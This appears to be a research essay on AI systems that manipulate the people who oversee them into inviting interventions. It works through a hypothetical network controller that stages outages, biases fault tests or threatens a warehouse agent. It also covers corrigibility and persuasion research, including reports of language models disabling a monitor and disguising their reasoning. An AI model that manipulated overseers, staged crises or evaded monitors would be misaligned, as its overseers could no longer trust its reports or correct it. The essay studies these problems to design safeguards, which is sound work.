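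In separate comments, davidad warned that conversations with language models shape their users' beliefs and values, and that once this has happened it is probably too late to act as if it had not. He advised influencing the exchange while it is going on, by insisting on honesty and learning to notice and challenge increasingly subtle deceptions. That helps an agent that can recognize a deception, but the warehouse agent cannot tell whether a report about the far side of the network is deceptive.

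### Lakin's case for self-defence

Lakin asks whose actions could best prevent the harm, rather than treating piercing as necessarily an objective fact. In *Protecting agent boundaries* (2024), he describes a cat that someone stabs with a sword. There had to be a sword, it had to meet the cat, and the cat had to fail to dodge or resist it. Each condition suggests a way to prevent the injury, but for AI safety the post develops only the last, making the potential victim better at defending itself. Its examples include an AI assistant that filters out adversarial information and another that negotiates on a person's behalf.

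Lakin does not simply blame the intruder, because other people's boundaries are hard to know and anyone who accepts every boundary others declare is easy to exploit. He thinks a person who finds conversation distracting should usually become less distractible. But he accepts that self-defence sometimes fails, as when someone blows an airhorn in another person's ear, and that society then rightly blames the person with the horn.

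He also doubts that manipulation is unavoidable. He thinks people can resist propaganda unless someone can scan their brain, run the scan forward and work out which words would produce the desired response. He compares this to breaking encryption, which is possible in theory but not in practice. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024), Lakin similarly remarks that if one party could simulate another in enough detail, the other would no longer be sovereign from the first party's point of view, and the idea of a boundary would no longer make sense.

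For an AI agent, this exception may be the normal case. If the warehouse agent runs on a commercially available model, the network controller can obtain the same model, give it a similar description of a warehouse and test a thousand messages before sending the one that works best. This rehearsal needs no information from inside the agent, so Critch's companion measure of outward leakage, exfiltration, would not register it. The rehearsal would be less accurate if the agent had private memory or ran on a different model from the one the controller tested. A human site manager is less exposed to this method because the controller cannot buy a copy of the manager.

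The table applies these approaches to the four routes and to an honest warning.

| Approach | One-sided argument | False fault report | Threat | Staged outage | Honest warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No infiltration | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| No piercing | Permits | Probably permits | Probably permits | Probably permits a slowdown, probably forbids a complete cut | Permits |
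| No communication | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids if in words | Permits | Forbids |
| Self-defence | Permits, but an adviser could add the missing facts | Permits, but an independent meter could expose it | Permits, but a second network supplier would weaken it | Permits, but a second supplier would limit the damage | Permits |

Self-defence is the only approach that offers some protection against all four routes without restricting honest warnings, but it doesn't forbid any of the routes, and its success depends on the agent's resources. A warehouse agent that correctly believes the controller can badly disrupt its work needs another supplier, and clearer thinking will not help it. A filtering assistant would have to be nearly as capable as the controller to notice what the controller had left out, and the warehouse agent would then depend on a second powerful system for advice.

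A commenter on Lakin's post worried that people would use defensive power to strike inside others' boundaries, as they have done with almost every weapon. Lakin shared the worry but made an exception for encryption, which strengthens defence without strengthening attack. A meter and a spare network line are defences of the same kind.

### Objections to the whole approach

Other critics doubt that any definition of a boundary could hold against a capable adversary. One, also writing under Lakin's post, imagines an AI system that wants to hurt a man called Steve but is forbidden to affect anything inside his boundary. It creates minds that Steve would care about and hurts them, without ever telling him. A designer could add a rule against this, but the critic argues that a sufficiently clever system will find methods no human thought to forbid, so closing every loophole people can find would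 give Steve little protection. The critic would rather work on building systems that have no wish to hurt him.

People wrote the list of four routes, so the same objection applies to it. A controller that could not approach the warehouse agent directly might influence the company that writes the agent's software updates. This is a convincing argument against a guarantee, but a much weaker one for dropping the rules altogether. The critic accepts that boundaries may be useful when no clever AI system is actively trying to do harm. A controller with only a mild interest in getting into the router may not search for a fifth route once the four obvious ones are closed. How strong that interest is likely to be depends on what the controller gains from a request.

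Another commenter argued that every definition fails in one of two ways. A narrow boundary leaves easy ways to torture or destroy the agent without touching it. A very wide one, which might cover the agent's entire state, has to be crossed all the time in ordinary life. People would need to work out which crossings the agent had implicitly accepted, so protection would then depend entirely on implied consent. A participant fairly objected that nobody had shown this for every possible definition. A similar conjecture in the thread, also offered without proof, is that rules about the state of a boundary that don't refer to what is inside it will very probably be either too weak to protect the inside or so strict that they harm it.

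Bandwidth is an example of where the wide version fails. If the warehouse's share of the regional network lies inside its boundary, the controller crosses that boundary whenever it gives more capacity to another site at the warehouse's expense, but if the share lies outside, the controller can halve it without crossing the boundary. When a commenter asked a similar question about food, Lakin answered that a boundary might extend far enough to include property rights. The commenter replied that the food belongs to the farmer, so a property rule would protect the farmer and leave the person who needs to eat without a claim.

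A contract could give the warehouse a claim of its own. Suppose the network operator guarantees each site a minimum bandwidth, and a meter outside the controller's reach checks it. The warehouse's owner then explicitly consents to any reduction that leaves bandwidth above the minimum, and does so before there is a router for the controller to get into. A cut below the minimum is a breach whatever the controller's purpose, so nobody has to prove that the controller staged a crisis. The contract also makes threats easier to recognize, because a controller that offers to withhold guaranteed bandwidth is threatening a breach, even if it describes the loss as congestion. The contract doesn't protect against the one-sided argument or the false fault report, since neither takes away anything it promised.

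## When a controller gains from being asked

The more a controller gains from a request, the harder it will try to get round a rule. Suppose the network controller values entering the scanner router at 1. If it behaves honestly, the warehouse agent asks for help in 20% of weeks, so the controller's expected gain is 0.2 a week. If it stages a crisis, it loses 0.1 but raises the chance of a request to 90%. Its expected gain is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, four times as much as when it behaves honestly.

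The gate creates this incentive by making a request the only way into the router. The controller then benefits from anything that produces requests, such as an outage. Without the gate, it could enter whenever it wanted, and an outage would be no use to it.

The controller gains from staging a crisis whenever *v*(*q* − *p*) > *c*, where *v* is the value of intervening, *p* and *q* are the chances of a request under honest conduct and under staging, and *c* is the value the controller gives up to stage the crisis. With the numbers above, *v* only has to exceed 1/7, or about 0.14, so even a mild interest in the router would be enough. The operator could deter staging by punishing it, but only if the expected punishment exceeds the 0.6 that staging adds. If the operator catches one staged crisis in ten, the punishment must outweigh the value of six interventions.

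A controller could come to value intervening for ordinary reasons. Its operator might reward it for each successful repair, or access to the routers might help it with another part of its job.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent that runs a car factory and can lobby the public about a button that ends petrol-car production. The agent's reward is 2 for each petrol car made before the press, -2 for each one made after it, and 1 for each electric car made at any time. Each time step of lobbying reduces its output by one car out of ten. With these rewards, the agent lobbied to delay the press. When Holtman raised the reward for electric cars after the press to 2, the lobbying stopped, and at 2.5 the agent lobbied for people to press the button sooner. The simulated agent predicts its toy world perfectly, so these results show which behavior is rewarded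 in that world. Trained systems may behave differently.

Trained agents similarly sought instructions in an experiment in Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), though their world was almost as simple. An agent earned rewards for picking fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered a signal that changed its goal. When Hudson added a large reward for each goal change, the agent often ignored ripe fruit beside it and went after supervised fruit to get the signal.

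### A formal model of shutdown

Most formal work on how AI systems might influence their instructions belongs to the study of corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) offers a model that fits a request gate well. Its running example is a chatbot that aims to keep a person talking and can steer the conversation so that the person doesn't switch it off. The paper does not discuss invitations, but declining to invite the controller can be treated as a shutdown instruction, since both are meant to stop the system from acting. The table lists the model's five steps in order, with this application in the last column.

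| Step | Shutdown model | Request gate |
|---|---|---|
| *D*₁ | The AI system acts before the human decides | The controller sends messages and allocates bandwidth |
| *H* | The human tells the system to stop (0) or lets it continue (1) | The warehouse agent declines to invite the controller (0) or invites it (1) |
| *D*₂ | The system decides whether to comply | The controller decides whether to stay out |
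| *S* | The system has stopped (0) or continues (1) | The controller is out (0) or intervenes (1) |
| *U* | The human's utility | The warehouse's utility |

Deciding to comply and actually stopping are separate steps because a system may be unable to stop everything it has started. For example, it might have created other programs that keep running without it.

Carey and Everitt then define three conditions. In the formulas, *o* stands for what the human observes before deciding, and *U*₀ for the human's utility if the system stops.

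- Obedience: *P*(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. The system always stops when the human tells it to. The "do" means that this must hold even if someone forces the instruction in circumstances where the human would not normally give it.
- Vigilance: if *E*[*U* | *o*] < *E*[*U*₀ | *o*], then *H* = 0. The human stops the system whenever, given these observations, letting it continue is worse on average than stopping it. A vigilant human may also stop it more often than necessary.
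- Caution: *E*[*U*₀] ≥ 0. Stopping the system leaves the human, on average, no worse off than a neutral baseline, which the model sets at 0.

A system that meets all three conditions is beneficial, meaning that *E*[*U*] ≥ 0. The proof is short.

1. Let *A* be the set of observations for which continuing is worse than stopping.
2. When the observation is in *A*, a vigilant human tells the system to stop, and an obedient system stops. The human therefore gets *E*[*U*₀ | *o*].
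3. When the observation is outside *A*, continuing is at least as good as stopping, so the human gets at least *E*[*U*₀ | *o*].
4. Averaging over all observations gives *E*[*U*] ≥ *E*[*U*₀], and caution ensures that *E*[*U*₀] is at least 0.

The conditions are strict. Carey and Everitt prove that if vigilance has any chance of failing, the system does harm under some set of human values, because the human might care enormously about the cases where vigilance fails. Suppose the warehouse agent wrongly admits the controller once in 10,000 requests, and that one session does enough damage to cancel the benefit of 100,000 ordinary repairs. The average loss per request then equals the benefit of ten repairs.

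They also show why caution has to be a separate condition. Leaving an obedient system running under a vigilant human overseer is never worse than stopping it, even if the human's values change in ways that don't undermine that vigilance. But a system can meet that standard by making itself indispensable, so that stopping it would be a disaster.

### How induced requests break the conditions

Software enforces most of the obedience required at a request gate, because the controller cannot enter without a token. Obedience still fails if a program the controller left on the router during an earlier session keeps running after the token expires. The gate also makes vigilance easier in one respect, because an agent can keep the controller out by ignoring its messages, whereas a chatbot continues when a person stops paying attention to it.

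An agent that agrees to everything gets no such protection. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an example in which acting yields a utility of −2, staying off yields −1, and the overseer always replies "on". The AI system waits for permission, sends a truthful message and acts only after the reply. This satisfies the paper's definition of corrigibility, but the overseer still gets the worse result.

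Vigilance doesn't protect an agent that has been deceived. Suppose an unnecessary router session lowers the warehouse's payoff by 1, because the controller copies data during it, and refusing leaves the payoff unchanged. An agent that believes a false fault report invites the controller when it should have refused.

A staged crisis breaks caution instead. If the controller throttles the line, the warehouse might lose 10 in missed deliveries by refusing the controller, but only 1 by admitting it. The agent is vigilant because it correctly chooses the smaller loss, and the controller is obedient because it enters only with permission. The warehouse still loses 1 compared with a week in which the controller left the line alone. Engineered dependence works the same way over a longer period. If the controller gradually takes over fault-finding until the site has no technician who can do it, refusing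 becomes expensive without any sudden outage.

A threat breaks a different condition depending on whether the controller would carry it out. If it would, refusing leaves the warehouse worse off than the baseline, so caution fails. If the controller is bluffing, refusing is harmless, and an agent that gives in is not vigilant.

Carey and Everitt argue that a cautious system that ensures vigilance cannot use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. Their definitions give somewhat weaker protection, because both vigilance and caution are defined as averages. Suppose a router repair is worth 5 to the warehouse when the reported fault is real and −3 when it is not. If one report in five is false, accepting is worth 3.4 on average, so an agent that always accepts is vigilant even on days when the controller lies. It would remain vigilant until 62.5% of the reports were false.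 Vigilance similarly permits truthful but selective information, because whether a decision is vigilant depends on what the overseer knows.

Averaging also weakens caution. A controller could give the warehouse generous bandwidth on nine days out of ten, when refusing is worth 2, and stage an outage on the tenth, when refusing is worth −10. The average value of refusing is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8, so the controller counts as cautious even though it stages an outage every ten days.

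Carey and Everitt acknowledge such a limit. Their example is a system that cures cancer but also manipulates a person into granting it more computing power. A vigilant person would let it continue, because the cure outweighs the manipulation. The theorem guarantees that the person benefits overall, but not that they granted all access without being manipulated. A request gate needs both guarantees. Otherwise, a controller that does a lot of good could also induce requests for router sessions that nobody needed and still be beneficial overall. A contract's guaranteed minimum bandwidth is stricter than caution here, because extra bandwidth on Monday doesn't excuse a cut below the minimum on Tuesday.

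If the router breaks by itself, refusing help may lead to as large a loss as it does after a staged outage, and caution as defined doesn't depend on who caused the loss. For a request gate, the neutral baseline would have to be what the warehouse could expect if the controller behaved honestly, including natural faults. Someone would then have to estimate that baseline without relying on the controller's figures.

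### Paying the controller the same either way

Utility indifference is meant to remove the incentive through compensation. Carey and Everitt trace it to a 2010 report by Stuart Armstrong and a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. In the original setting, a system that is told to shut down also receives a reward that makes up for what it loses by stopping. At a request gate, a controller that isn't asked would receive as much as it could expect to gain from being asked. Honest conduct is then worth 1 every week, whether or not the agent asks. Staging a crisis is worth 0.9, the same 1 minus the 0.1 it takes to stage, so the controller no longer gains by it.

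The compensation equals the expected value of an intervention, whatever the actual result would have been, so the controller still has a reason to do the repair well when the agent does ask.

Holtman built a version of this into the factory agent. When people press the button, the agent receives what it could have earned if nobody had pressed it, minus what it can still earn afterwards. The lobbying disappeared in all five comparison runs, including one where a single step of lobbying could move the press by five time steps.

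Compensation also distorts planning. Holtman's corrected agent plans roughly as though nobody will press the button, even though it can predict the press exactly. In one run, it spent the last step before the press building an improved production line that it never used. A compensated network controller would plan as though every site were about to ask for help. It might keep repair tools ready at all forty-one sites but have no reason to prepare for the weeks when they manage alone.

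A more serious weakness is that the compensation doesn't cancel other rewards for the same behavior. Holtman tested this by changing how many cars the factory made in a step if the agent pressed or disabled the button in that step. A 1% loss of output was enough to stop the agent from interfering. When output was unchanged, the agent was indifferent, and when output rose by 1%, it always either pressed the button or disabled it. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found the same weakness in a simple version of utility indifference. The system accepted shutdown if avoiding the button carried a small penalty, but avoided the button if it could gain slightly by using the button's parts.

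The network controller would have such a side reward, because it can send bandwidth it takes from the warehouse to another site. If the extra traffic there is worth 0.15 to the controller, staging yields 1.05, compared with 1 for honest conduct. This gain is hard to eliminate by design, since moving bandwidth between sites is the controller's main job.

Holtman recommends making interference so physically difficult that side rewards rarely justify the effort. In one design, a remote centre regularly sends the agent a signed message that permits it to keep its normal goal. People "press the button" by telling the centre to stop sending these messages, and the agent could prevent this only by cracking the encryption or attacking the centre for its key. That difficulty doesn't deter a controller at a request gate, because the controller can induce the agent to sign a request and has no need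 to steal the agent's key.

### Ignoring the gains from influence

Causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to Jessica Taylor's work of 2016, changes how the system evaluates its plans. The system imagines one world in which someone forces the instruction to continue and another in which someone forces the instruction to stop. It chooses the plan that maximizes

*E*[*R*ₙ | do(*H* = 1)] + *E*[*R*ₛ | do(*H* = 0)],

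where *R*ₙ is its normal reward and *R*ₛ is a reward for stopping properly. The two worlds have fixed weights, so the system gains nothing from making one instruction more likely. Unlike a system under utility indifference, it also prepares for both, which gives it a reason not to create helper programs that it couldn't later stop. Under this rule, a controller that simply values being inside the router would leave the bandwidth alone, because it takes the request as given and staging only adds a cost.

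Path-specific objectives, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2022, generalize this idea. A designer draws a causal diagram and marks the paths through which the system may pursue its reward. The system ignores gains that come through any other path. Causal indifference is the special case that excludes the path from the system's earlier conduct to the instruction.

Closing that one route may not be enough. Suppose the controller no longer values access for its own sake, but the operator gives it a reward of 1 for each fault it repairs. In the imagined world where the agent asks for help, the request arrives whatever the controller does, but the controller earns the reward only if there is a fault to repair. There is a fault in 20% of weeks if the controller behaves honestly and in 90% if it stages outages, which reduces its payoff by 0.1. The payoffs are again 0.2 for honesty and 0.8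 for staging, because the controller now gains from repairing the outage rather than from the request.

The designer could also prevent the controller's conduct from affecting whether faults occur. The controller would then have no reason to cause faults, but it would also have no reason to prevent them. Rewarding the controller for each hour the scanners work would be better, because an outage would then count against it. This would remove the reward for unnecessary repairs, but the controller may still have other uses for access to the router.

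Carey and Everitt also point out that a causally indifferent controller loses a motive to inform the agent well. Such a controller disregards every effect of its conduct on the request, so it gets no credit for a warning that leads the warehouse agent to ask for help. Something else in its objective must therefore reward honest warnings.

Carey and Everitt prove that both kinds of indifference can make a system safe to instruct, but the proofs assume that an indifferent system leaves the human vigilant, which is in doubt at a request gate. They also construct a case where this assumption fails. In that case, manipulating the human increases the system's normal reward, by however small an amount, and a manipulated human may fail to request shutdown when they want it. Under either kind of indifference, the system manipulates the human and then obeys the resulting instruction. The human's expected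 utility is −1/4, which is worse than if the system had shut down.

### Putting such objectives into trained systems

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximizes an ordinary reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. If any policy meets all three conditions, the algorithm returns a beneficial one. But vigilance and caution both refer to what the human truly values, and a designer who could write that down could tell the system to pursue it directly and would have much less need for instructions. The problem is worse for a request gate, because its main attraction was that the controller needs to know very little about anyone's values. Carey and Everitt suggest partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, and penalties for large or irreversible effects. Such a penalty might discourage a complete cut in bandwidth, but a brief slowdown that the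 controller later reverses would probably incur little penalty.

Some researchers would instead leave the system uncertain about what people want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes the best-known result of this kind, the off-switch game. A system unsure of its objective has a reason to preserve its off-switch, because a person's decision to use it is evidence that continuing would be bad. The system loses that reason if it treats its goal as settled, because it then sees an override only as interference. Similarly, a controller that wanted to learn whether the warehouse needed help would have some reason not to stage an outage, because a request it had manufactured would be weak evidence of need.

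This reason can fail in two ways. First, a system may believe that it can correct for its own manipulation. In another example from Carey and Everitt, a person prefers one of three options, and manipulation makes them report the next option on the list. A system that expects this shift manipulates the person and then chooses the option before the one they report. If the person was immune to the manipulation, the expected utility is −2/3. Leaving the person alone and obeying them would have achieved +2/3, whether or not they were immune.

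The system may also contain an error that it has no information about. Carey describes a game in which there is a 10% chance that the system's reward function has a sign error. In half of those cases, the system ignores the instruction to shut down and causes a loss of 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value and outweighs the largest possible gain of 2. When Carey hard-coded the system to obey a shutdown instruction, the person could achieve an expected value of 0.9. That advantage vanished once the faulty system could take a route on which nobody had the chance to give the instruction. A request gate is also a hard-coded rule, and a controller can get around it by inducing a request.

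*The Oversight Game* (2025) contrasts the use of uncertainty with Nayebi's strict ranking of a system's goals. In that ranking, set out in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, deference, truthfulness and low impact come above the system's task. A strict order handles the side reward better than compensation does, because no amount of extra traffic at another site could justify a false fault report. It still relies on an overseer who sometimes says no, as the paper's example of the overseer who always replies "on" shows.

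Most of these proposals concern one AI system and one human, as *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) observes, but the network controller deals with forty-one sites. If its objective ignored only the warehouse's requests, the controller could still gain from an outage there, because the outage could frighten other sites into asking for help. The designer would have to make the objective also ignore how the controller's conduct at each site affects requests from all the others.

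It is also unclear what ordinary training produces. According to *The Veto Variable*, some researchers expect systems that are roughly willing to accept correction to become more willing, while others take seriously the possibility that training produces systems that protect their goals, and no result yet settles the question.

Hudson has the most practical recent proposal. It lets the system refuse a change of goal without penalty, so the system has no reason to work to prevent one. The reward for each action is the value the action would have if the system refused all changes, plus a small bonus for choosing to accept them. The bonus depends on the system's choice and is the same whether or not a change arrives, so the system can't increase its reward by provoking one. In the fruit experiment, this method came closest to the intended behaviour.

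An invitation could count as a change of goal, from running the regional network to repairing one router. The controller would then run the network as though no invitation could divert it, and switch to the repair if invited. It would gain nothing by throttling the warehouse to get an invitation. But Hudson notes that the method doesn't strictly discourage interference when the controller loses nothing by it, so a side effect that benefits the controller could still lead it to interfere.

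Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using programming tasks they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read each model's reasoning and would shut the model down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the prompt told the models to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to almost zero. The models still tried to cheat in about 92% of cases, which is intended, because the method changes how a system responds to correction but leaves its original goal in place.

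These results come from prompt instructions, and Hudson leaves training language models on such a goal to future work. The models also had a reason to avoid an intervention, whereas a controller at a request gate has a reason to attract one. Hudson relies on the original goal to keep people informed and to make shutdown harmless. For a request gate, the corresponding conditions are vigilance and caution, and induced requests break both.

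## Advisers who report the problem and also supply the remedy

A controller can induce requests by deciding what the inviting agent learns, without lying, threatening anyone or changing the bandwidth. This can work even if the agent is vigilant, meaning that it refuses whenever admitting the controller would be worse on average. Kamenica (2019) distinguishes this kind of influence, which works by providing information, from changing someone's incentives (for example, with a payment or a threat of violence) and from making an action easier to carry out. Economists have studied it in two settings that resemble a request gate: advocates who choose which evidence to gather, and experts who diagnose a fault and then sell the repair.

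### Choosing a test that finds too many faults

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, such as which forensic tests to order, but must report the full result. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By choosing the investigation that yields the most convictions, the prosecutor gets the judge to convict 60% of defendants, even though she reasons perfectly and knows why the prosecutor chose it.

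The same numbers can be applied to the warehouse. Suppose the scanners drop their connections 100 times, and 30 of these faults need the network controller's repair, while a restart would clear the other 70. A repair session is worth 1 to the warehouse if it is needed and −1 if it isn't, and refusing is worth 0. The warehouse agent therefore invites the controller when a repair is at least 50% likely to be needed. Without further information it would never do so, because the probability is only 30%.

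The controller now commits to a diagnostic test that reports "needed" whenever a repair is needed and in 3/7 of the cases when it isn't.

| | Test reports "needed" | Test reports "not needed" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 faults that need the repair | 30 | 0 |
| 70 faults that a restart would clear | 30 | 40 |

A report of "needed" is right exactly half the time, so the agent invites the controller on all 60 occasions. It gains 30 from the needed sessions and loses 30 on the unneeded ones, so it ends up no better off than if it had never invited the controller. With an accurate test, it would have gained 30. The agent still counts as vigilant, because inviting was never worse on average than refusing. Carey and Everitt's guarantee also holds, because it only rules out the agent ending up below zero.

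In general, if intervention is needed with probability *p*, and the agent invites the controller when it puts that probability at *t* or above, with *p* below *t*, the controller can get invited in *p*/*t* of cases. Here that is 0.3/0.5 = 60%. It can't do better, because if the test returned "needed" more often, that result would be less than 50% reliable and the agent would ignore it.

A test like this could look like ordinary caution. It might flag every router that loses more than 1% of its data, which would catch all the broken routers and 3/7 of the sound ones. An auditor looking for missed faults would find none, because every report of "not needed" would be correct. Kamenica and Gentzkow make a similar observation about a car salesman who frankly tells some customers that a car is not for them. This makes the other customers trust him more, and ideally for him, just enough to buy.

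Earlier, it seemed workable to define honest conduct as telling the agent whatever the controller has reason to think would change the decision. A controller with this test meets that standard. It publishes the error rates and reports every result, and it doesn't know which of the 60 faults a restart would clear because it chose not to find out. Honest conduct would also have to include using the most informative test reasonably available. That duty is harder to enforce, since someone has to know which better tests exist.

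### What the controller needs for this to work

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't hide or change the result once it is known. This restriction helps the controller, because without it the controller would always report "needed", the agent would learn nothing from the report, and it would never invite the controller. Software makes the commitment easy, because the controller can publish its diagnostic program and let someone else run it. A designer might well ask for this as a safeguard, but it would also make the agent trust a test that the controller had chosen for its own benefit.

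The commitment doesn't have to be complete either. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a central bank that sometimes issues its official report and otherwise issues whatever message a political leader wants, and the firm reading it cannot tell which. Suppose the controller can secretly override the router test in 20% of cases and always uses the override to report "needed". That produces 14 false reports per 100 faults. If the official test produces 16 more in the remaining cases, the total is again 30, and the agent still invites the controller 60 times. The agent stops believing the reports, and so stops inviting the controller, only when overrides exceed three cases in seven.

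Uncertainty about the agent is a bigger obstacle for the controller. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who, unlike the judge, does not know how common guilt is. If only 20% of the warehouse's faults needed a repair and the agent knew this, just 37% of the "needed" reports from the test above would be correct, and the agent would never invite the controller in. But the network controller sees faults at forty-one sites and probably knows better than the warehouse agent how often they need repair. It may be the agent's source for that figure. Robertson finds that persuasion is also less effective on a judge who is strongly averse to losses.

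A forum post also called *Bayesian persuasion*, by an economist new to AI alignment, connects this model with worries about persuasive AI. The discussion there raises the problem that in most real cases nobody could list every possible state of the world. This makes the model less useful for predicting open-ended conversation, but it fits a router fault well, because the fault either needs a repair or doesn't.

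The agent can do much better if it commits in advance to a stricter rule, such as inviting the controller only when the need is at least 90% likely. The controller's best test then produces 3.3 false reports per 100 faults instead of 30, and the agent gains 26.7 of the possible 30. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that, when both sides can commit, a receiver can force full disclosure by threatening to take the sender's least preferred action whenever any doubt remains. The agent must stick to its rule, because if it reconsiders each case on its merits, it will accept a report that is 60% reliable, and the controller will have no reason to offer a better one. Under this rule, the warehouse loses good repairs if no test can reach 90%.

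### Services whose buyer cannot judge the need

The persuasion model lets the controller design a test freely. Mechanics and doctors have less freedom, but their customers have the further problem that they cannot tell, even afterwards, whether the repair or treatment was the one they needed. Economists call such goods and services credence goods. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) count lawyers, taxi drivers, computer specialists and financial advisers among the sellers.

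*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the example of a car that needs either a new fuse or a new engine. A new engine gets the car running in both cases, so an owner who pays for one never learns whether a fuse would have been enough. The paper calls replacing the engine unnecessarily overtreatment. Undertreatment is a repair that leaves the fault in place, which the owner does notice, and overcharging is billing for an engine after fitting a fuse. An unneeded session at a request gate corresponds to overtreatment. The controller's repair clears every scanner fault, including those that a restart would have cleared, so the scanners' recovery is not evidence that the session was necessary.

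Some evidence suggests that overtreatment is common. A Swiss study that Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite found that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. A survey for the American Department of Transportation estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. Other research found that the frequency of Caesarean births responded to the difference in fees between a Caesarean and a normal delivery. The Swiss figure alone is weak evidence, because doctors' families may differ from other patients in ways besides knowledge, but medical need does not easily explain the response to fees.

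### When honest advice pays

Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that ordinary prices can eliminate overtreatment under three conditions.

- All customers are equally likely to have the serious problem and value a repair equally.
- Customers stay with the expert who made the diagnosis, for instance because a second diagnosis would cost too much.
- Customers can verify which treatment they received, or the expert is liable for a treatment that fails to fix the problem, or both.

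An expert who both diagnoses a problem and repairs it has an incentive to recommend the repair with the higher profit margin. Suppose a minor repair costs the expert 2 and a major one costs 6, and the customer can verify which one was performed. At prices of 4 and 10, the expert earns 2 on the minor repair and 4 on the major one, and so recommends the major one to everybody. At prices of 6 and 8, the margins are 4 and 2, and everybody gets the minor one. At prices of 6 and 10, the expert earns 4 either way and has no reason to misreport. Customers can infer this from the prices and will pay more for advice they can trust, so equal margins are also the most profitable for the expert.

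If customers can't verify the treatment but the expert is liable for failures, a single price for all repairs has the same effect. An expert who has to fix the problem and is paid 8 whichever repair is used will choose the cheapest one that works. If customers can verify the treatment and the expert is also liable, the margin on the major repair only needs to be no larger than the margin on the minor one.

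A request gate's log lists every operation, which makes it easy to verify what the controller did. The network controller's margin is harder to verify because it includes the value of access to the router, which the warehouse can't read from a price list. Dulleck and Kerschbamer themselves call it a very strong assumption that customers know the expert's costs. They also assume that an expert who earns the same either way gives the right treatment, and that customers know this. Equal margins therefore have the same weakness as utility indifference. A small side benefit from access is enough to make the controller prefer the unneeded session.

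The forty-one sites also differ, which breaks the condition that customers be identical. When customers differ in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, an expert without competitors carefully diagnoses those who probably have a minor problem and sells the rest the major treatment without an honest diagnosis. *Too Much or Too Little* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov, 2023) confirms that such overprovision arises when customers differ mainly in the expected cost of serving them properly. By analogy, the sites with older equipment would get the routine sessions that nobody had shown they needed.

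Spare capacity gives an expert more reason to sell unnecessary work. A taxi driver who takes a detour loses other fares at a busy time of day but loses little at a quiet one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer advise customers to look for an expert with a long queue. An AI controller that can repair many routers at once may never have a long queue.

The model assumes that chance determines which problem the customer has, so an expert can exaggerate a fault but never cause one. This assumption is too favourable to the controller, and the results therefore don't rule out a crisis staged by the controller.

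### The laboratory experiment

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested the theory with 936 students. They played 16 rounds in groups of eight, half as sellers and half as buyers. In each round, a seller posted one price for a minor treatment and another for a major one, and a buyer decided whether to trade. Buyers needed the major treatment half the time but didn't know when. The minor treatment cost the seller 2 points and the major one 6. An adequate treatment was worth 10 points to the buyer, and anyone who didn't trade received 1.6. Four points were worth one euro, and participants earned about 14 euros on average.

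The researchers switched four features on and off, which gave 16 versions of the market. Liability meant that the seller could not provide an inadequate treatment. Verifiability meant that the seller had to charge for the treatment actually provided. Reputation let buyers recognize sellers they had dealt with before, and competition let them choose among four sellers.

The table gives averages. All columns except the last are for markets without competition or reputation. The efficiency column shows the share of possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved.

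| Rule in force | Buyers who traded | Efficiency | Undertreatment | Overtreatment | Overtreatment with competition and reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% | 6% | 10% |
| Verifiability only | 50% | 16% | 60% | 5% | 19% |
| Liability only | 82% | 84% | Impossible | 3% | 13% |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Impossible | 3% | 9% |

Verifiability achieved almost nothing in practice, although in theory it should have worked as well as liability. It failed because only about 4% of price lists had the equal margins that would have kept sellers honest, while about 95% made the minor treatment more profitable. For a request gate, this is a reason not to rely on a complete log of what the controller did.

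The low rates of overtreatment offer limited reassurance about controllers, because most sellers earned more from the minor treatment and so had a financial reason not to overtreat. A controller that values access has the opposite incentive. A controller that the designer has made indifferent is more like the few sellers whose prices gave them equal margins on both treatments. Under verifiability, those sellers overtreated 40% of the buyers who needed only the minor treatment, though they earned nothing extra by it. The figure is uncertain because so few sellers chose such prices, but it counts against the assumption that an indifferent expert will be honest.

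Competition lowered prices by about two points and brought more buyers into the market, but it did not make sellers more honest about what buyers needed. With both competition and reputation, overtreatment rose in every row of the table, and the rise was statistically significant wherever at least one rule applied. A reputation can only reflect what buyers notice, and buyers could tell when a treatment had failed but not when a major treatment had been unnecessary, because the problem was gone either way.

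Even with no rule in force, 27% of sellers gave every buyer the appropriate treatment in all 16 rounds. A person cheated by one mechanic may find an honest one among the next four. The warehouse and the other forty sites all deal with the same controller, so they can't try another.

### Separating diagnosis from intervention

The most direct remedy is to have one party decide whether a repair is needed and another carry it out. Many countries separate doctors from pharmacies for this reason. In Japan, where doctors often both prescribe and sell drugs, research cited by Dulleck and colleagues found that the profit on each drug influenced prescriptions, after accounting for patients' health. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (Bester and Dahm, 2014) proves that in its model the best possible outcome can always be achieved if the customer can hire different agents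 for diagnosis and treatment.

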